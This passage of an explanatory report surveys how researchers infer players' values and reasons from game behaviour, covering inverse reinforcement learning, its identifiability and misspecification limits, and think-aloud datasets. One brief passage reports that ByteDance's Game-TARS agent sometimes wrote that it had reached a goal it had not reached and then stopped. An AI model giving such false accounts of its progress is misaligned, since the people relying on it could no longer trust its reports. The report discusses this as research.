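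This works only if the player understands the scoring and β stays the same when the cost changes. A player who thinks the two scores are added together will look like someone with w = 1, whatever the cost of sharing.

### From single choices to whole games

In a real game, most moves earn a reward later, if at all. Picking up an onion scores nothing and is worth doing only because it may lead to a soup that scores. Inverse reinforcement learning therefore defines the value of a move as the reward it brings now plus the reward the player can expect afterwards. Researchers usually give later rewards slightly less weight, using a discount factor γ. With γ = 0.9, a point earned one step from now is worth 0.9 points now.

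The computer starts with an arbitrary reward function and works out how someone with that reward function would play. It compares this play with the recorded human play, adjusts the reward function to reduce the difference, and repeats. The method is slow in complicated worlds because each round requires solving the whole game again.

Oliveira and colleagues, whose kitchen game opened this report, used a small neural network as the reward function. It takes in 18 numbers that describe the situation, such as where the chef is standing relative to the onions, the bridge and the stove, which way the chef is facing, and who is holding an onion, and it outputs a single number, the reward. In each cycle, the researchers' program trained an artificial chef to collect as much of this reward as possible and counted how often the chef ended up in each situation. The program then raised the reward for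 situations that people had been in more often than the artificial chef, and lowered it for situations they had been in less often.

The method can handle very large datasets. Rawat and Rust describe a Google Maps project that inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips, using a reward function with 360 million parameters, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. However, recommending a good route doesn't require knowing whether drivers avoid a hill because they dislike hills or because they wrongly think the road is slow.

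Even when the choice rule is exactly right, more than one reward function fits the same play. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out the standard result that behaviour determines the reward function only up to a "potential", a number attached to each situation that the player gains on arriving and gives back on leaving. Suppose a chef gets a bonus of 90 points for picking up an onion and loses 100 points one step later, whatever happens in between. With γ = 0.9, the later loss counts as 90, so the two cancel and the chef plays as if neither existed. Researchers can exclude such extras by assuming that rewards depend only on the situation, not the move, as Oliveira and colleagues' network does. That assumption is reasonable, but researchers don't learn it from the data.

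### Learning altruism from a cooking game

Oliveira and colleagues wanted to know whether an AI system could learn a group's values from how its members play. They recruited 300 adults in the United States, 190 who identified as White and 110 as Latino. Earlier research had described Latinos in the US as more collectivist, so the team expected them to share more.

Each participant played three 60-second rounds without knowing that the other chef was a program. In the first and last rounds, the participant had the easy left-hand side of the kitchen, and the program called for help every time its chef walked past the bridge empty-handed. In the middle round they swapped sides, and the program left onions on the bridge for a randomly chosen half of the participants but never for the other half.

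In the first round, Latino participants gave away 0.24 onions for each soup they delivered, and White participants gave 0.14. Participants whose partner had helped them in the middle round gave about twice as much in the last round as in the first, while those who got no help hardly changed how much they gave. Both the helped and unhelped participants had just played on the harder side of the kitchen, so that experience alone can't explain the increase, and the help must have mattered. It may have made people grateful, and may also have changed their beliefs about how others play this game.

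The team trained its reward functions on the first round only. It cut the record into 2,958 trips, each of which begins when a player picks up an onion and ends when the player puts it in the pot or on the bridge. Only 476 trips ended at the bridge. The team trained one reward function on the Latino participants' trips and another on the White participants'. For comparison, it trained a third on the sharing trips and a fourth on the trips without sharing.

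| Training data | Weight on the other chef having an onion | Weight on onions in one's own pot |
|---|---|---|
| Trips without sharing | 0 | 1 |
| White participants | 0.08 | 1 |
| Latino participants | 0.27 | 1 |
| Sharing trips only | 1 | 1 |

These weights serve much the same purpose as w in the worked example. The team also calculated a sharing ratio, the average learned reward along a sharing trip divided by the average along a cooking trip. The ratios ranked in the same order as the weights. Even the reward function trained without any sharing had a ratio above zero, because both kinds of trip pass through some of the same situations, such as holding an onion.

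The researchers then moved the onions, counters and starting positions to make six new kitchens. Sharing took fewer steps than cooking in three of them, more steps in two and about as many in one. Without further training, the Latino reward function had a higher sharing ratio than the White one in every kitchen.

Their last test replaced the kitchen with a game about donating money. An artificial agent starts with 5 units and a poorer agent starts with 2. At each of 100 steps, both lose 1 unit, or 2 units one time in five. Every six to ten steps, the richer agent receives a salary of 5, 10 or 15 units and the poorer one receives 2. At each step, the richer agent can keep its money or donate 1 unit, and it suffers a penalty if its balance falls to zero. The agent with the Latino weights donated more often than the agent with the White weights, and both tended to give more when they had plenty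 and the poorer agent had run out. The difference remained when the researchers doubled the number of steps or changed the odds of the larger expense.

### What the kitchen results can support

The difference between the two groups is probably real, but it is of little use for predicting how much any one person will share. The averages differed by only 0.10, while the standard deviation was 0.28 among Latino participants and 0.21 among White participants. If sharing followed a bell curve, which can only be approximately true because nobody can share a negative amount, a randomly chosen Latino participant would share more than a randomly chosen White participant about 61% of the time. A partner that inferred a player's generosity from their group would often be wrong.

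The groups also differed in gender balance, with women making up 78% of the White participants and 52% of the Latino participants. Men shared more than women in the first round, and the researchers report that the effect of gender was twice as large as that of cultural group. The cultural difference remained when they controlled for gender, age and politics, but the reward functions were learned from the raw trips, without those controls. Some of the gap between 0.08 and 0.27 may therefore come from gender.

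Some of it may also come from consistency. In the worked example, a player with w = 0.6 shares 27% of the time when β is 1 but only 12% of the time when β is 2, though the player is just as kind. A player's many moves in the kitchen contain more information than a single yes-or-no choice. But every participant played in the same layout, where what a player gave up by helping hardly varied, and kindness and consistency are hardest to separate under those conditions.

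The learned rewards can be applied to the six new kitchens, but no participants played in them, so we don't know whether people would behave as those rewards predict. The sharing ratio is also calculated from the learned rewards, not by counting the onions people gave away, so it would be surprising if the reward function with the larger weight on the other chef's onion usually had the lower ratio.

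The donation task depends even more on decisions by the researchers. They, rather than the agent, matched "other agent has onion" to "other agent has the resource", and "onions in pot" to "I have the resource". Someone else might have matched "I have the resource" to another feature on the list, "agent has onion", and got different weights. Once the features are matched, an agent that puts a weight of 0.27 on the other's having something will naturally tend to give more than one that puts 0.08 on it. It would be more interesting to test whether Latino and White participants differ in the same way when they make the donations themselves, which Oliveira and colleagues name as a next step.

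They also acknowledge that they measured participants' behaviour but not their beliefs about the other chef or their intentions towards it. Someone who shared may have cared about the other chef, expected help after the swap or taken the exclamation mark on the bridge for an instruction. Rajesh Rao, the senior author, says in the University of Washington's account of the study that he expects the approach to scale with a greater amount and variety of data from each culture. More people and more tasks would give better estimates of how much each group shares, but only tasks that distinguish between these explanations would help show why.

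### Why behaviour alone can't settle the question

Every inference so far has rested on the assumption that players try, more or less successfully, to get what they value. Armstrong and Mindermann examined what can be inferred without that assumption. They describe a person as a reward function and a planner, which is the procedure, biases included, that turns the reward function into moves. An observer sees only the moves, and for any reward function, there is some planner that would turn it into exactly those moves.

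If a chef always puts onions in their own pot, an observer can explain it in three ways. The chef may value cooking and act on that value (the rational reading), hate cooking and reliably pick the move they value least (the anti-rational reading), or value nothing and cook from habit (the indifferent reading). All three predict every move equally well, though the last two sound absurd. They would also fit the chef's moves in any number of new kitchens, because the observer can always adjust the description of how the chef turns values into moves.

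The worked example has the same problem. The choice rule uses only the product of β and value, so reversing the sign of both leaves the predicted choices unchanged. A player with β = −1 who wants both chefs to lose points behaves exactly like the kind player with β = 1 and w = 0.6, for either amount the player gives up by sharing. Changing that amount narrowed the possible explanations only because the example did not consider negative values of β.

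Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest theory that fits, as scientists normally would, doesn't help here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the description. Each absurd reading needs little more than the list of moves and a line or two of code, such as "do this whatever the reward". A sensible reading has to be longer because it must specify real human biases in detail. For anchoring, in which an irrelevant number affects how much people will pay for something, it would have to include why the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Any sensible reading also has a mirror image, with the goals and the planner both reversed, that is almost exactly the same length.

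Whatever a machine does on a person's behalf, some reward function consistent with that person's behaviour would make the result at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the sensible reading is longer, but they acknowledge that they can't prove it, because nobody has a formal definition of "sensible". They do prove the ambiguity itself, but that doesn't mean motives are unknowable. People constantly judge each other's motives and often agree, so they must share assumptions that they did not get from watching behaviour, for example that others rarely work against their own interests. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and suggest building them into the machine. The assumptions are not the same everywhere, though. In a 1984 comparison that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour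 in systematically different ways. A team that wants an AI to learn the values of different cultures would have to decide whose way of explaining behaviour to build in.

A close fit between model and data doesn't show that the inferred motives are right either. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that if a person makes every available move at least occasionally, some reward function will reproduce the whole pattern of choices under the usual choice rule. This holds even if the person doesn't decide by that rule, in which case the reward function may have little to do with what they want.

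A similar limit applies to beliefs. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) finds that an agent's behaviour can fit several different sets of beliefs about how the world works. These may lead to different actions once the situation changes. For a chef who shares in the hope of repayment, the relevant belief is about what the other chef will do next.

### When the assumptions are slightly wrong

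Even a researcher who accepts that people roughly pursue what they value will make slightly wrong assumptions about how people choose. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out which mistakes the common methods can tolerate.

One of their encouraging results is that a researcher can use the choice rule even if people don't follow it exactly. As long as people make the best move in each situation more often than any other, the inferred reward function will have the right best moves. A researcher who assumes perfect play has no such guarantee. The guarantee also doesn't cover some important people, such as daily smokers who want to quit, because their most frequent choice is not the one they value most.

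Even with a wrong β, the inferred reward function will rank all ways of playing in the right order, but this is guaranteed only for the game in which the researcher collected the data. In the worked example, all three players prefer keeping to sharing when sharing means giving up 4 points, and a researcher with the wrong β would still infer that preference correctly. When sharing means giving up only 1 point, the selfish player still prefers to keep, while the other two prefer to share. A researcher who assumed β = 0.25 for a kind player whose β is really 1 would conclude that the player is selfish, and would wrongly predict that they prefer to keep in this second game.

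Mistakes about how much players discount the future, or about how their moves affect the world, are worse. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measured the damage as a distance between two reward functions, from 0 to 1, where 0 means that they rank all ways of playing identically. They proved that a tiny error in either the discount factor or the assumed consequences of moves can lead to a distance of 0.5, at which the two reward functions are almost unrelated.

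The chef with the cancelling bonus and loss shows how this can happen. At γ = 0.9, a bonus of 90 and a later loss of 100 make no difference. If γ is really 0.91, the loss counts as 91 and the chef loses a point on every onion. With a bonus of 90,000 and a loss of 100,000 instead, the chef loses a thousand points on every onion, far more than any soup is worth. A researcher who assumes γ = 0.9 can't tell from the chef's moves whether the chef's rewards include this huge bonus and loss.

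Nobody thinks real cooks have such feelings about onions, which limits how much the theorem matters in practice. It shows that a good result isn't guaranteed, not that results are usually bad. Skalse and Abate say researchers might avoid the problem by considering only plausible reward functions, provided the true one is among them.

Their other main result, which is harder to dismiss, is that two people can behave almost identically and still have very different preferences. A player who shares 51% of the time slightly prefers sharing, while one who shares 49% slightly prefers keeping. Telling them apart would take thousands of rounds, and a small flaw in the choice rule could reverse the answer, so strong preferences are much safer to infer than weak ones.

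Most methods also assume that a person's way of playing doesn't change. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier work on uncertain or biased people makes this assumption too. Players in public-goods games evidently learn as they go, and participants in Oliveira and colleagues' study changed how much they shared after being helped for just one minute. If a method treats early confusion and later understanding as one fixed policy, it will infer a motive the player never had.

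### Choosing better situations

One way to address these problems is to collect data in situations chosen to help reveal motives, as in the example of changing how much players give up by sharing. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) develops a method in which the learning system chooses the environments where it will observe someone acting, to find a reward function that also holds in other environments.

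A wrong β does less harm when the player faces a wide enough variety of choices. In the worked example, the player's own points always had a weight of 1. If the researcher estimates that weight as well and observes choices where sharing means giving up different numbers of points, a wrong β makes both weights too large or too small by the same factor. The ratio between them, which measures how kind the player is, is still correct.

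Oddly, the motives of perfectly consistent players are harder to infer. Someone who never shares at a cost of 4 and always shares at a cost of 1 reveals only that w is between 0.2 and 0.8. To narrow that range, the researcher would have to test costs in between. A less consistent player reveals more, because how often they share shows how strongly they prefer one option to the other.

Observing a player in new situations can't rule out the possibility that they want to lose but plan badly. Ruling it out requires an assumption about how people plan, and it would be better for the researcher to test that assumption than to adopt it for convenience.

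### Testing how people plan

In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested such an assumption on more than 1,000 people. They created 121 two-player board games loosely related to tic-tac-toe, with different board sizes and rules. In some, the second player gets two moves at the start, and in others, completing a line means losing.

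They compared people with a computer model they call the Intuitive Gamer. For each possible move, the model looks one step ahead and estimates how much the move would advance its own line and block the opponent's. It then selects a move with the choice rule described above, so better moves are more likely but not certain. They also tested an "expert" version, which looks about five moves ahead and evaluates positions in more detail, and a version that moves at random.

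In one experiment, 302 people played 40 of the new games and tic-tac-toe against one another, each game only once, making 9,892 moves in total. On a typical move, the Intuitive Gamer assigned the person's actual choice about 1.7 times the probability that the expert model did, and about twice the probability that random play did. It explained moves best of the three in 37 of the 41 games. Another 314 people watched recordings of these games and predicted the next move, and the Intuitive Gamer was again closest to their predictions.

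The same model explains how people judge games they have never played. The researchers asked 238 people to read the rules and estimate how likely each side was to win. To imitate this, they had the Intuitive Gamer play itself six times and averaged the results. These averages accounted for 81% of the variation in people's estimates between games, compared with 65% for the expert model. Because people disagreed with each other, no model could do much better than 82%.

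This helps separate the planner from the reward, because the researchers had good reason to think they knew the reward. The rules define how to win, and most players presumably wanted to. With the goal more or less known, a researcher could infer the planner from the moves, then use it to infer the motive in a game where the motive is unknown.

Suppose a player fails to block an opponent who is two moves from winning. A researcher who assumes perfect play will conclude that the player wanted the opponent to win, and will infer a reward function that includes kindness. But if people look only one step ahead, the player probably didn't notice the threat. An artificial partner that infers goals during play would repeatedly mistake oversights for kindness if its designers assumed perfect play.

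Collins and colleagues take a small step in this direction by analysing draw offers. Opponents accepted 83 of the 142 offers, and the model's estimate of who was winning explained much of who accepted. Players were also somewhat more willing to reject a draw and keep playing, even from a slightly worse position, if people had judged the game to be fun. A reasonable account of how players assess their chances can therefore help researchers detect a motive other than winning. The researchers describe this analysis as exploratory, and the sample of offers is small.

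The model does worse on tic-tac-toe, which everyone already knows, and on games where completing a line means losing. Towards the end of a game, when there are fewer moves to consider, models that look further ahead fit about as well. The model has also been tried on only one family of competitive board games, so a researcher who applied it to a cooking game would be assuming that people plan cooking tasks the way they plan moves in those board games.

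How far ahead people look may also change from moment to moment. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, allowed for this when inferring rewards from records of 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking cars on a simulated highway. Standard inverse reinforcement learning assumes that players take the whole future into account. Kim and colleagues instead trained several policies that share one reward function but plan different distances ahead, and a network that sets the weight of each policy in each situation.

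On held-out data from the crossing, the model's top prediction matched the person's move 65% of the time, compared with 55% for the standard method. On the highway, the figures were 72% and 63%. A version that kept the same mixture of distances throughout each game did worse than one that could change it from moment to moment, which supports the idea that foresight varies.

The inferred reward also differed from what people did, which is necessary because a reward that only restated their behaviour would not explain it. At the crossing, the reward was higher for walking forward than for standing still in all ten combinations of road position and distance from the nearest car, yet people stood still more often than they walked in six of them. Under the model, therefore, people waited so that they could cross safely later, not because they liked standing at the roadside.

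Copying people's moves still predicted them best, with 69% at the crossing and 79% on the highway. The model's advantage would have to be in explaining the moves, and the evidence for that is modest so far. On the highway, people who scored higher for impulsive behaviour on a questionnaire showed larger changes in inferred foresight when they came near another car. But the size of these changes varied considerably when the researchers retrained the model on the same data, so part of the pattern may come from the training. Kim and colleagues suggest putting players under time pressure. If inferred foresight then shortened, that would be good evidence that it measures something real.

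### Adding other kinds of data

Skalse and Abate also recommend combining moves with other sources of information. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) describes a system that learns from examples in which the researcher already knows the reward function. It can learn how people with a given goal tend to behave, including their characteristic mistakes, so nobody has to write down a theory of how they plan.

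Examples of play with known motives are hard to get, but researchers can create them by paying players to pursue particular goals. In a two-player cooking game, one group might earn money only for their own soups and another for both chefs' soups, and the system could learn how each group plays. It would then have to apply what it learned to unpaid players whose motives nobody set, and people may pursue their own goals differently from goals they are paid to adopt.

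Researchers can also ask players why they made a move. An accurate one-sentence answer can distinguish a kind player from one who thought the scores were added together, a distinction that no change in the payoffs could reveal.

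## Recording players' reasons in their own words

Researchers have four main ways to get players to explain themselves. They can ask players to speak while they play, explain each move right after making it, or answer short questions during a pause. They can also give players a partner they need to inform or persuade.

The chef who puts an onion on the bridge could explain the move while making it or afterward. In a think-aloud report, the chef speaks while playing and might mutter "miles away, here you go" as the onion lands. The remark coincides with the move, but it is only a fragment, and someone with 60 seconds to make soup has little attention to spare for talking. In a retrospective report, the researcher stops the game after the move and asks about it, so the chef can give a full sentence about the other chef's long walk. This report is clearer, but the chef has had time to settle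 on a reason that sounds good, and the stops break up the round.

A prepared question, such as whether the two scores count together, would reveal a misread rule at once, but only if the researcher had anticipated that mistake. In a message to the partner, the chef might offer onions now in return for onions after the swap. That shows a hope of repayment without the researcher having to ask, but the chef wrote it to influence the partner and may have left out anything that wouldn't help. With all four methods, what players say may be inaccurate, and saying it may change how they play.

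### An explanation after every move

In *Automated Rationale Generation*, Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019) collected explanations from people playing Frogger, an arcade game in which a frog has to cross a busy road and then a river. They wanted the explanations to train a program that could justify a computer-controlled frog's moves in everyday language.

The researchers' version of the game paused for 10 seconds after each move and switched on the player's microphone. Speech-recognition software transcribed the player's explanation of the move, and the player could correct the text. In early trials, people often repeated a move for the same reason as before, so the researchers added a button that reused the last explanation. At the end, each player stepped through a replay of the whole game and could edit any explanation again. Sixty people explained more than 2,000 moves this way,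 in sessions that averaged 36 minutes.

Players reviewed their own reasons, so the researchers didn't have to clean the data by hand, and each correction came from the only person who knew what the text should say. The review also let players improve their reasons. For example, someone who jumped left by mistake could see in the replay that the jump avoided a truck.

The researchers then trained a network that works much like a translation program. It takes in the board as a string of symbols, along with the frog's position, its latest move and its remaining lives, and produces an explanation word by word. One version received only the 7 × 7 squares around the frog and gave short explanations about nearby cars. Another received the whole board and gave longer ones that mentioned later moves. In one of the longer explanations, the "laws" have to line up before the frog can jump across them.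 The speech-recognition software had probably transcribed "logs" as "laws", some players had missed the error, and the network had learned it.

In one study, 128 people watched five short videos, each showing a move. Each video came with the network's explanation, a random one from the players, and one that three researchers had agreed was the best human explanation. People rated the network's explanations well above the random ones and below the best human ones. In a second study, 48 people had more confidence in a frog with the whole-board explanations, while 15 had more confidence in a frog with the shorter ones.

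These ratings measure whether an explanation sounds right, not whether it is true. Ehsan and colleagues acknowledge that their explanations, which are what a person might have said in the same position, need not reveal how the program controlling the frog made its decision.

Unlike the system in the Frogger study, a current language model can write a fluent explanation of a move without first learning from 60 players. Researchers now ask how closely such explanations relate to the moves. Parfenova (2026), in *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?*, tested this on 200 chess endgame puzzles. The move was easy to work out from an explanation that more or less named it. Once Parfenova removed those hints, the explanation helped only slightly more than the position on the board. Yet a plausible explanation taken from a different puzzle made the model less likely to choose the correct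 move, so the text can affect the choice even when it is unrelated to the position.

The source of an explanation also matters. *Three-Body Alignment* (2026) divides chess explanations into three classes by source, one of which is grandmasters' annotations. A model asked to sort them was right 63% of the time from the text alone and 72% when it also had the position, compared with 33% for guessing. The explanations evidently carry traces of their source, and a system trained on them would probably learn those traces too.

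### Short questions during a pause

In *MindCraft*, Bara, CH-Wang and Chai (2021) repeatedly asked players about the same few things, whereas Frogger players could say whatever they liked about a move. Pairs of people played a version of Minecraft, a game in which players gather and combine blocks, and each pair had to make a particular material. Usually each player knew only part of the recipe and had only some of the tools, so they had to work together.

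Every 75 seconds, a window popped up with three questions. One was about progress, such as whether anyone had made blue wool yet, another was about knowledge, such as whether the player knew how to make yellow wool, and the last was about what the player was making at that moment. While one player answered a question about themselves, the other answered the same question about their partner, and the game paused until both had finished.

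Pairing the questions lets the researcher check one player's belief against the other's answer. If one player says that the partner knows how to make yellow wool and the partner says no, the first player has a false belief, which may affect the next few moves. Without these answers, a researcher might think a player who was waiting for the wool was just being lazy.

Twenty-nine people played 100 games, which averaged a little over seven minutes and about four rounds of questions. Throughout the game, partners agreed about 80% of the time on what they had already made. They agreed on what each was currently making only 12% of the time at the start, but more than 60% by the end. Both players can see finished blocks, but not a plan their partner is still carrying out. Players who disagreed about the current task had exchanged fewer messages in the previous 75 seconds than players who agreed.

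The method records only what the researcher has thought to ask. All three MindCraft questions are about beliefs and current activity, so a player who made blue wool because they were tired of taking orders had no way to say so. The method would also miss a belief that a player formed and dropped between two pauses. The questions can also give players hints, since a player asked whether the partner has made blue wool may conclude that blue wool matters.

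Bara and colleagues also trained small networks to take one player's place and answer the questions about the other, using the video and chat up to that point. They scored the answers from 0 to 1, penalizing both wrong answers and missed ones. The best scores were 0.54 on progress, 0.49 on the partner's knowledge and less than 0.09 on the partner's current task, which had 21 possible answers. The network that did best on progress used only the video. These networks had only about 60 games to learn from, so their scores are weak evidence of what is possible now. A follow-up, *Towards Collaborative Plan Acquisition through Theory of Mind Modeling in Situated Dialogue* (2023), uses the same platform and also examines how two partners fill in the missing parts of each other's plan by talking.

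### Explaining oneself to a partner

Dividing the recipe and tools between players also made them talk more. In 32 pilot games, pairs exchanged 10 messages on average when both players had the full recipe and all the tools, and 28 when each had different parts of the recipe and different tools. A researcher who wants players to talk can therefore give them information they need to share. Most of what they say will be practical, though. For example, a request for cyan wool shows what a player lacks but reveals little about why they want it.

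In *Out of your mind*, Burchardi and Penczynski (2014) got players of economic games to write down their reasoning. Two people form a team, and each sends the other a suggested decision and a written argument for it. They send these messages simultaneously, so neither can copy the other's argument. After reading the partner's message, each makes a final decision, and one of the two is chosen at random to count for the team. A player who believes in a decision has a good reason to explain it clearly, because the partner's choice may be the one that counts.

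The researchers used the method to find out where people's reasoning starts when the best choice depends on what others choose. Almost 60% of the players who thought about others' reasoning began by assuming that someone who gave the choice no thought would pick exactly 50. About a third of all participants did not reason strategically at all. Players with different starting points can choose the same final number, so the researchers needed the messages to tell them apart.

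A player trying to persuade a partner may not give their own reason for a choice. Someone who, out of kindness, wants the team to be generous might write that the team will get something back, because a stranger is more likely to accept that argument. The researcher would then wrongly record that the player hoped for something in return.

A Google DeepMind team used a different kind of partnership to collect data for *SIMA 2* (2025), which describes an AI agent that plays three-dimensional video games. One person, the "Setter", watched the screen and gave live instructions while the other, the "Solver", controlled the character. Each instruction came before the action, so nobody could have made it up afterwards to fit what the player did. The team also had people play alone and describe their recordings later, and notes that these descriptions have no causal tie to what the player intended.

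To study reasons, however, a researcher wants the purpose and the moves to come from the same person, and here the Setter chooses the purpose while the Solver makes the moves. The Solver may go to the campfire only because the Setter said so, and the Setter doesn't have to say why. The team wanted its agent to reason, but recorded play doesn't contain reasoning, so the team had Google's language model Gemini write some to fit what happened on the screen.

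### Speaking while playing, and what to do with the recordings

Earlier think-aloud studies usually covered only a handful of people, because somebody had to transcribe every recording and work out the steps in it. Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, used software for both tasks. The 640 participants who thought aloud played the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers to make 24 using addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Each person had up to three minutes for each of 10 problems.

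Keeping people talking was difficult. Every 20 seconds, a program checked the sound level and prompted quiet participants to say more. After each problem, people also rated how much of their thinking they had said aloud, and those who gave themselves three out of five or less got another reminder. Even so, 1,240 of the 6,400 recordings contained nothing about the task. Some were silent, and the speech-recognition software Whisper tends to transcribe silence as "Thank you." The researchers removed these phrases automatically and used a language model to find other irrelevant transcripts. After further exclusions, 4,947 recordings from 541 people remained.

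Next, another language model turned each transcript into a map of the player's search. Suppose the numbers are 1, 3, 4 and 6, and a player says that six times four is 24 but that leaves the one and the three. On the map, a line labelled 6 × 4 runs from a point for the starting numbers to a new point with 1, 3 and 24. If the player then starts again with a different calculation, a second line leaves the starting point. A program checked each map for errors, such as a wrong calculation or a number that wasn't available, and sent faulty maps back for correction up to five times.

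The solution to this problem, 6 ÷ (1 − 3 ÷ 4), requires division. Participants solved only 20% of such problems, compared with 59% of the others. According to the maps, 47% of those who failed a division problem had never tried dividing. The maps can help distinguish players who tried division but didn't find the solution from those who never considered it, which wrong answers alone can't do. However, some players may have considered dividing without saying so.

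Two of the researchers also mapped 50 transcripts by hand, which took each of them a little over eight hours on average. Mapping the whole set at that rate would have taken 816 hours, or about 20 working weeks. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet did it in less than two hours for $74. Its results agreed with the two researchers' results somewhat less than theirs agreed with each other.

The choice of language model can affect the findings. With Claude's maps, people who set themselves one intermediate goal, such as making a 12 first, solved 65% of their problems, while those who set none solved 53%. With maps from two other models, which made more errors, patterns of this kind were weaker or disappeared. None of the maps can represent some thoughts, such as a player's remark that there has to be some multiplication somewhere, because the remark tells us something about how they plan but isn't yet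 a calculation.

Talking can also slow players down. Participants who spoke took an average of 125 seconds per problem, against 118 for a smaller group who played without instructions to speak. This hardly matters in an arithmetic puzzle, but a similar delay in a 60-second kitchen round could mean one fewer soup.

### Game-TARS: from a player's voice to training data

ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, has collected think-aloud reports on a much larger scale. Its *Game-TARS* (2025) describes a model that plays games with a keyboard and mouse. The team trained it on more than 500 billion tokens, the pieces of text and image that models process. About 127 billion of these came from people thinking aloud while playing about 500 games.

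While a person plays, the team's software records the screen, the keyboard and mouse, and the player's voice. Players must say what they are thinking during three or more key moments a minute. Speech-recognition software turns the speech into text, and a language model then removes noise from the text and makes it more logical.

The software then has to match the inputs to the pictures, because small recording delays make the inputs arrive late. Suppose a player presses a key to open a door, but the log places the key press just after the door opens. A model trained on this record would learn to predict the key press from the open door, which is no use in a real game, where the door stays shut until the model presses the key. To correct the delay, the software tracks the mouse cursor, which is visible on the screen and whose movements are also in the input log. It compares the cursor's path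 across the pictures with the logged movements and assigns each input to the picture in which it took effect.

Finally, the software combines all inputs between two pictures into one action and moves each thought to the later action that best matches its meaning. Most steps in the finished record contain only a picture and an action, but a few also have a thought. The record always begins with a thought that gives the plan and ends with one that gives a summary.

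The team prefers live speech because it considers it almost impossible to tell from a recording what the player was thinking. Explaining every action would make little sense, because the actions are only 50 to 100 milliseconds apart and a player who holds down a key to walk across a field has no new thought at each step. Even so, another 45 billion tokens of the team's training data came from recordings to which a language model later added the reasoning.

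To find out how often the finished model should reason, the team compared three settings:

| When the model reasons | Minecraft: tasks completed | Doom: score | Race: time to first checkpoint | 2048: score | Tokens per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 55% | 13.2 | 12.4 s | 445 | 22 |
| At every step | 45% | 7.2 | 11.3 s | 986 | 68 |
| At selected moments ("sparse thinking") | 63% | 11.5 | 9.3 s | 924 | 37 |

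Sparse thinking worked best in Minecraft and in the race. In Doom, a fast shooting game, the model did better without reasoning, and in the number puzzle 2048 it did slightly better when it reasoned before every move. When it reasoned constantly, the model sometimes wrote that it had reached a goal when it hadn't, and then stopped. The comparison supports having the model reason only when needed. It does not show that live speech makes better training data than explanations added later, because it varied how often the model reasoned and not where its training thoughts came from.

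*Lumine* (2025), published less than three weeks later by the same ByteDance research group, trained an agent on reasons written by annotators instead of the players. The annotators watched 10-second clips of people playing the adventure game Genshin Impact, marked the moments of decision and wrote a thought for each one as if they were the player. They produced about 15,000 thoughts for 15 hours of play. After training on these and on much more play without thoughts, the agent completed a five-hour storyline about as efficiently as people do. It played well after learning from reasons the players may never have had, so good play doesn't prove that the reasons in the training data were the players' own.

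### Are they still the player's thoughts?

The thoughts in the Game-TARS data begin as the player's own, but each processing step can remove information. Removing a cough or an "um" does little harm, but making a transcript more logical is riskier. A player might say "left, no, wait, is that a guard?" and then go right. If the clean-up turns this into a decision to go right because of the guard, the transcript still records the player's belief but omits the change of mind, which shows how the player decided.

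Language models tend to make thinking tidier than it is. Borchers, Vie and Azevedo (2026), in *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud*, compared 630 remarks by students solving chemistry problems with what OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote when told to think aloud as a student. The model's remarks were longer and followed more closely from what came before. Where one student had said only "Two atoms", the model set out to solve the whole problem step by step. When the model had more information about the problem, its remarks became tidier still, and it overestimated the students' chances of success even more. Because the model wrote new remarks rather than cleaning up existing ones, the study shows the direction in which a clean-up is likely to err, but doesn't measure the error in ByteDance's.

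Moving thoughts to the actions they match can be just as misleading. Suppose the chef says "I should help" but makes another soup before putting an onion on the bridge. Matching by meaning would move the remark to the onion, and the chef would seem to have helped at once. The edited record would lose the delay, which suggests that the chef wanted to help but wanted the points more, at least for a while.

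At a later stage of training, the team replaced some thoughts. It had found that some players stopped playing to talk, which left many thoughts attached to moments when they did nothing. Many other thoughts were too general to guide the next action. The team therefore looked for moments where the model predicted the wrong action when it didn't reason. It had the model write a new thought for each moment and kept the thought only if the model then predicted what the player had actually done. A language model rewrote the thoughts the team kept to make them shorter and clearer.

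This filter can remove thoughts that don't fit the action, but it can't determine which of the remaining thoughts is true. A player might put an onion on the bridge because "the other chef has a long walk" or because "the other chef will return the favor." The filter would accept either thought, so the record would contain whichever one the model wrote. The player's reason would still be ambiguous, but a first-person sentence would make it look settled.

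None of this is a fault in a system meant to play better, which was ByteDance's aim. A researcher studying why people made their moves could use much of the same pipeline, but would need to keep the original audio, the unedited transcript and the original timestamps, and mark every sentence a model wrote or changed.

### Thinking aloud in a game without instructions

For *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026) built a think-aloud dataset to study the players themselves. They used the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, which tests AI systems with puzzles on coloured grids. Players start without knowing the rules or the goal and have to discover both by pressing keys or clicking and watching what happens. Later levels add new rules or combine old ones.

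Participants first had to complete a practice game within 10 minutes while thinking aloud. Each then received three games, with up to an hour per game. The researchers told them that detailed explanations mattered more than speed, and a reminder appeared after about 10 seconds of silence. The dataset has 144 trajectories from 64 people, with 136,876 actions matched to what the players were saying. For comparison, Liu and colleagues added 250 published trajectories from language-model agents playing the same games.

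The researchers labelled three things in the records, the first of which is the discovery of rules. Two of them listed 354 rules across the games, for example that clicking a green support removes it. Code inside each game detects when a rule first takes effect, and OpenAI's language model GPT-5.6 Sol searches the transcript and the moves for the moment when the player first understands the rule. Sometimes the player says only "oh!", and the model has to infer from the next few moves what the player has realised.

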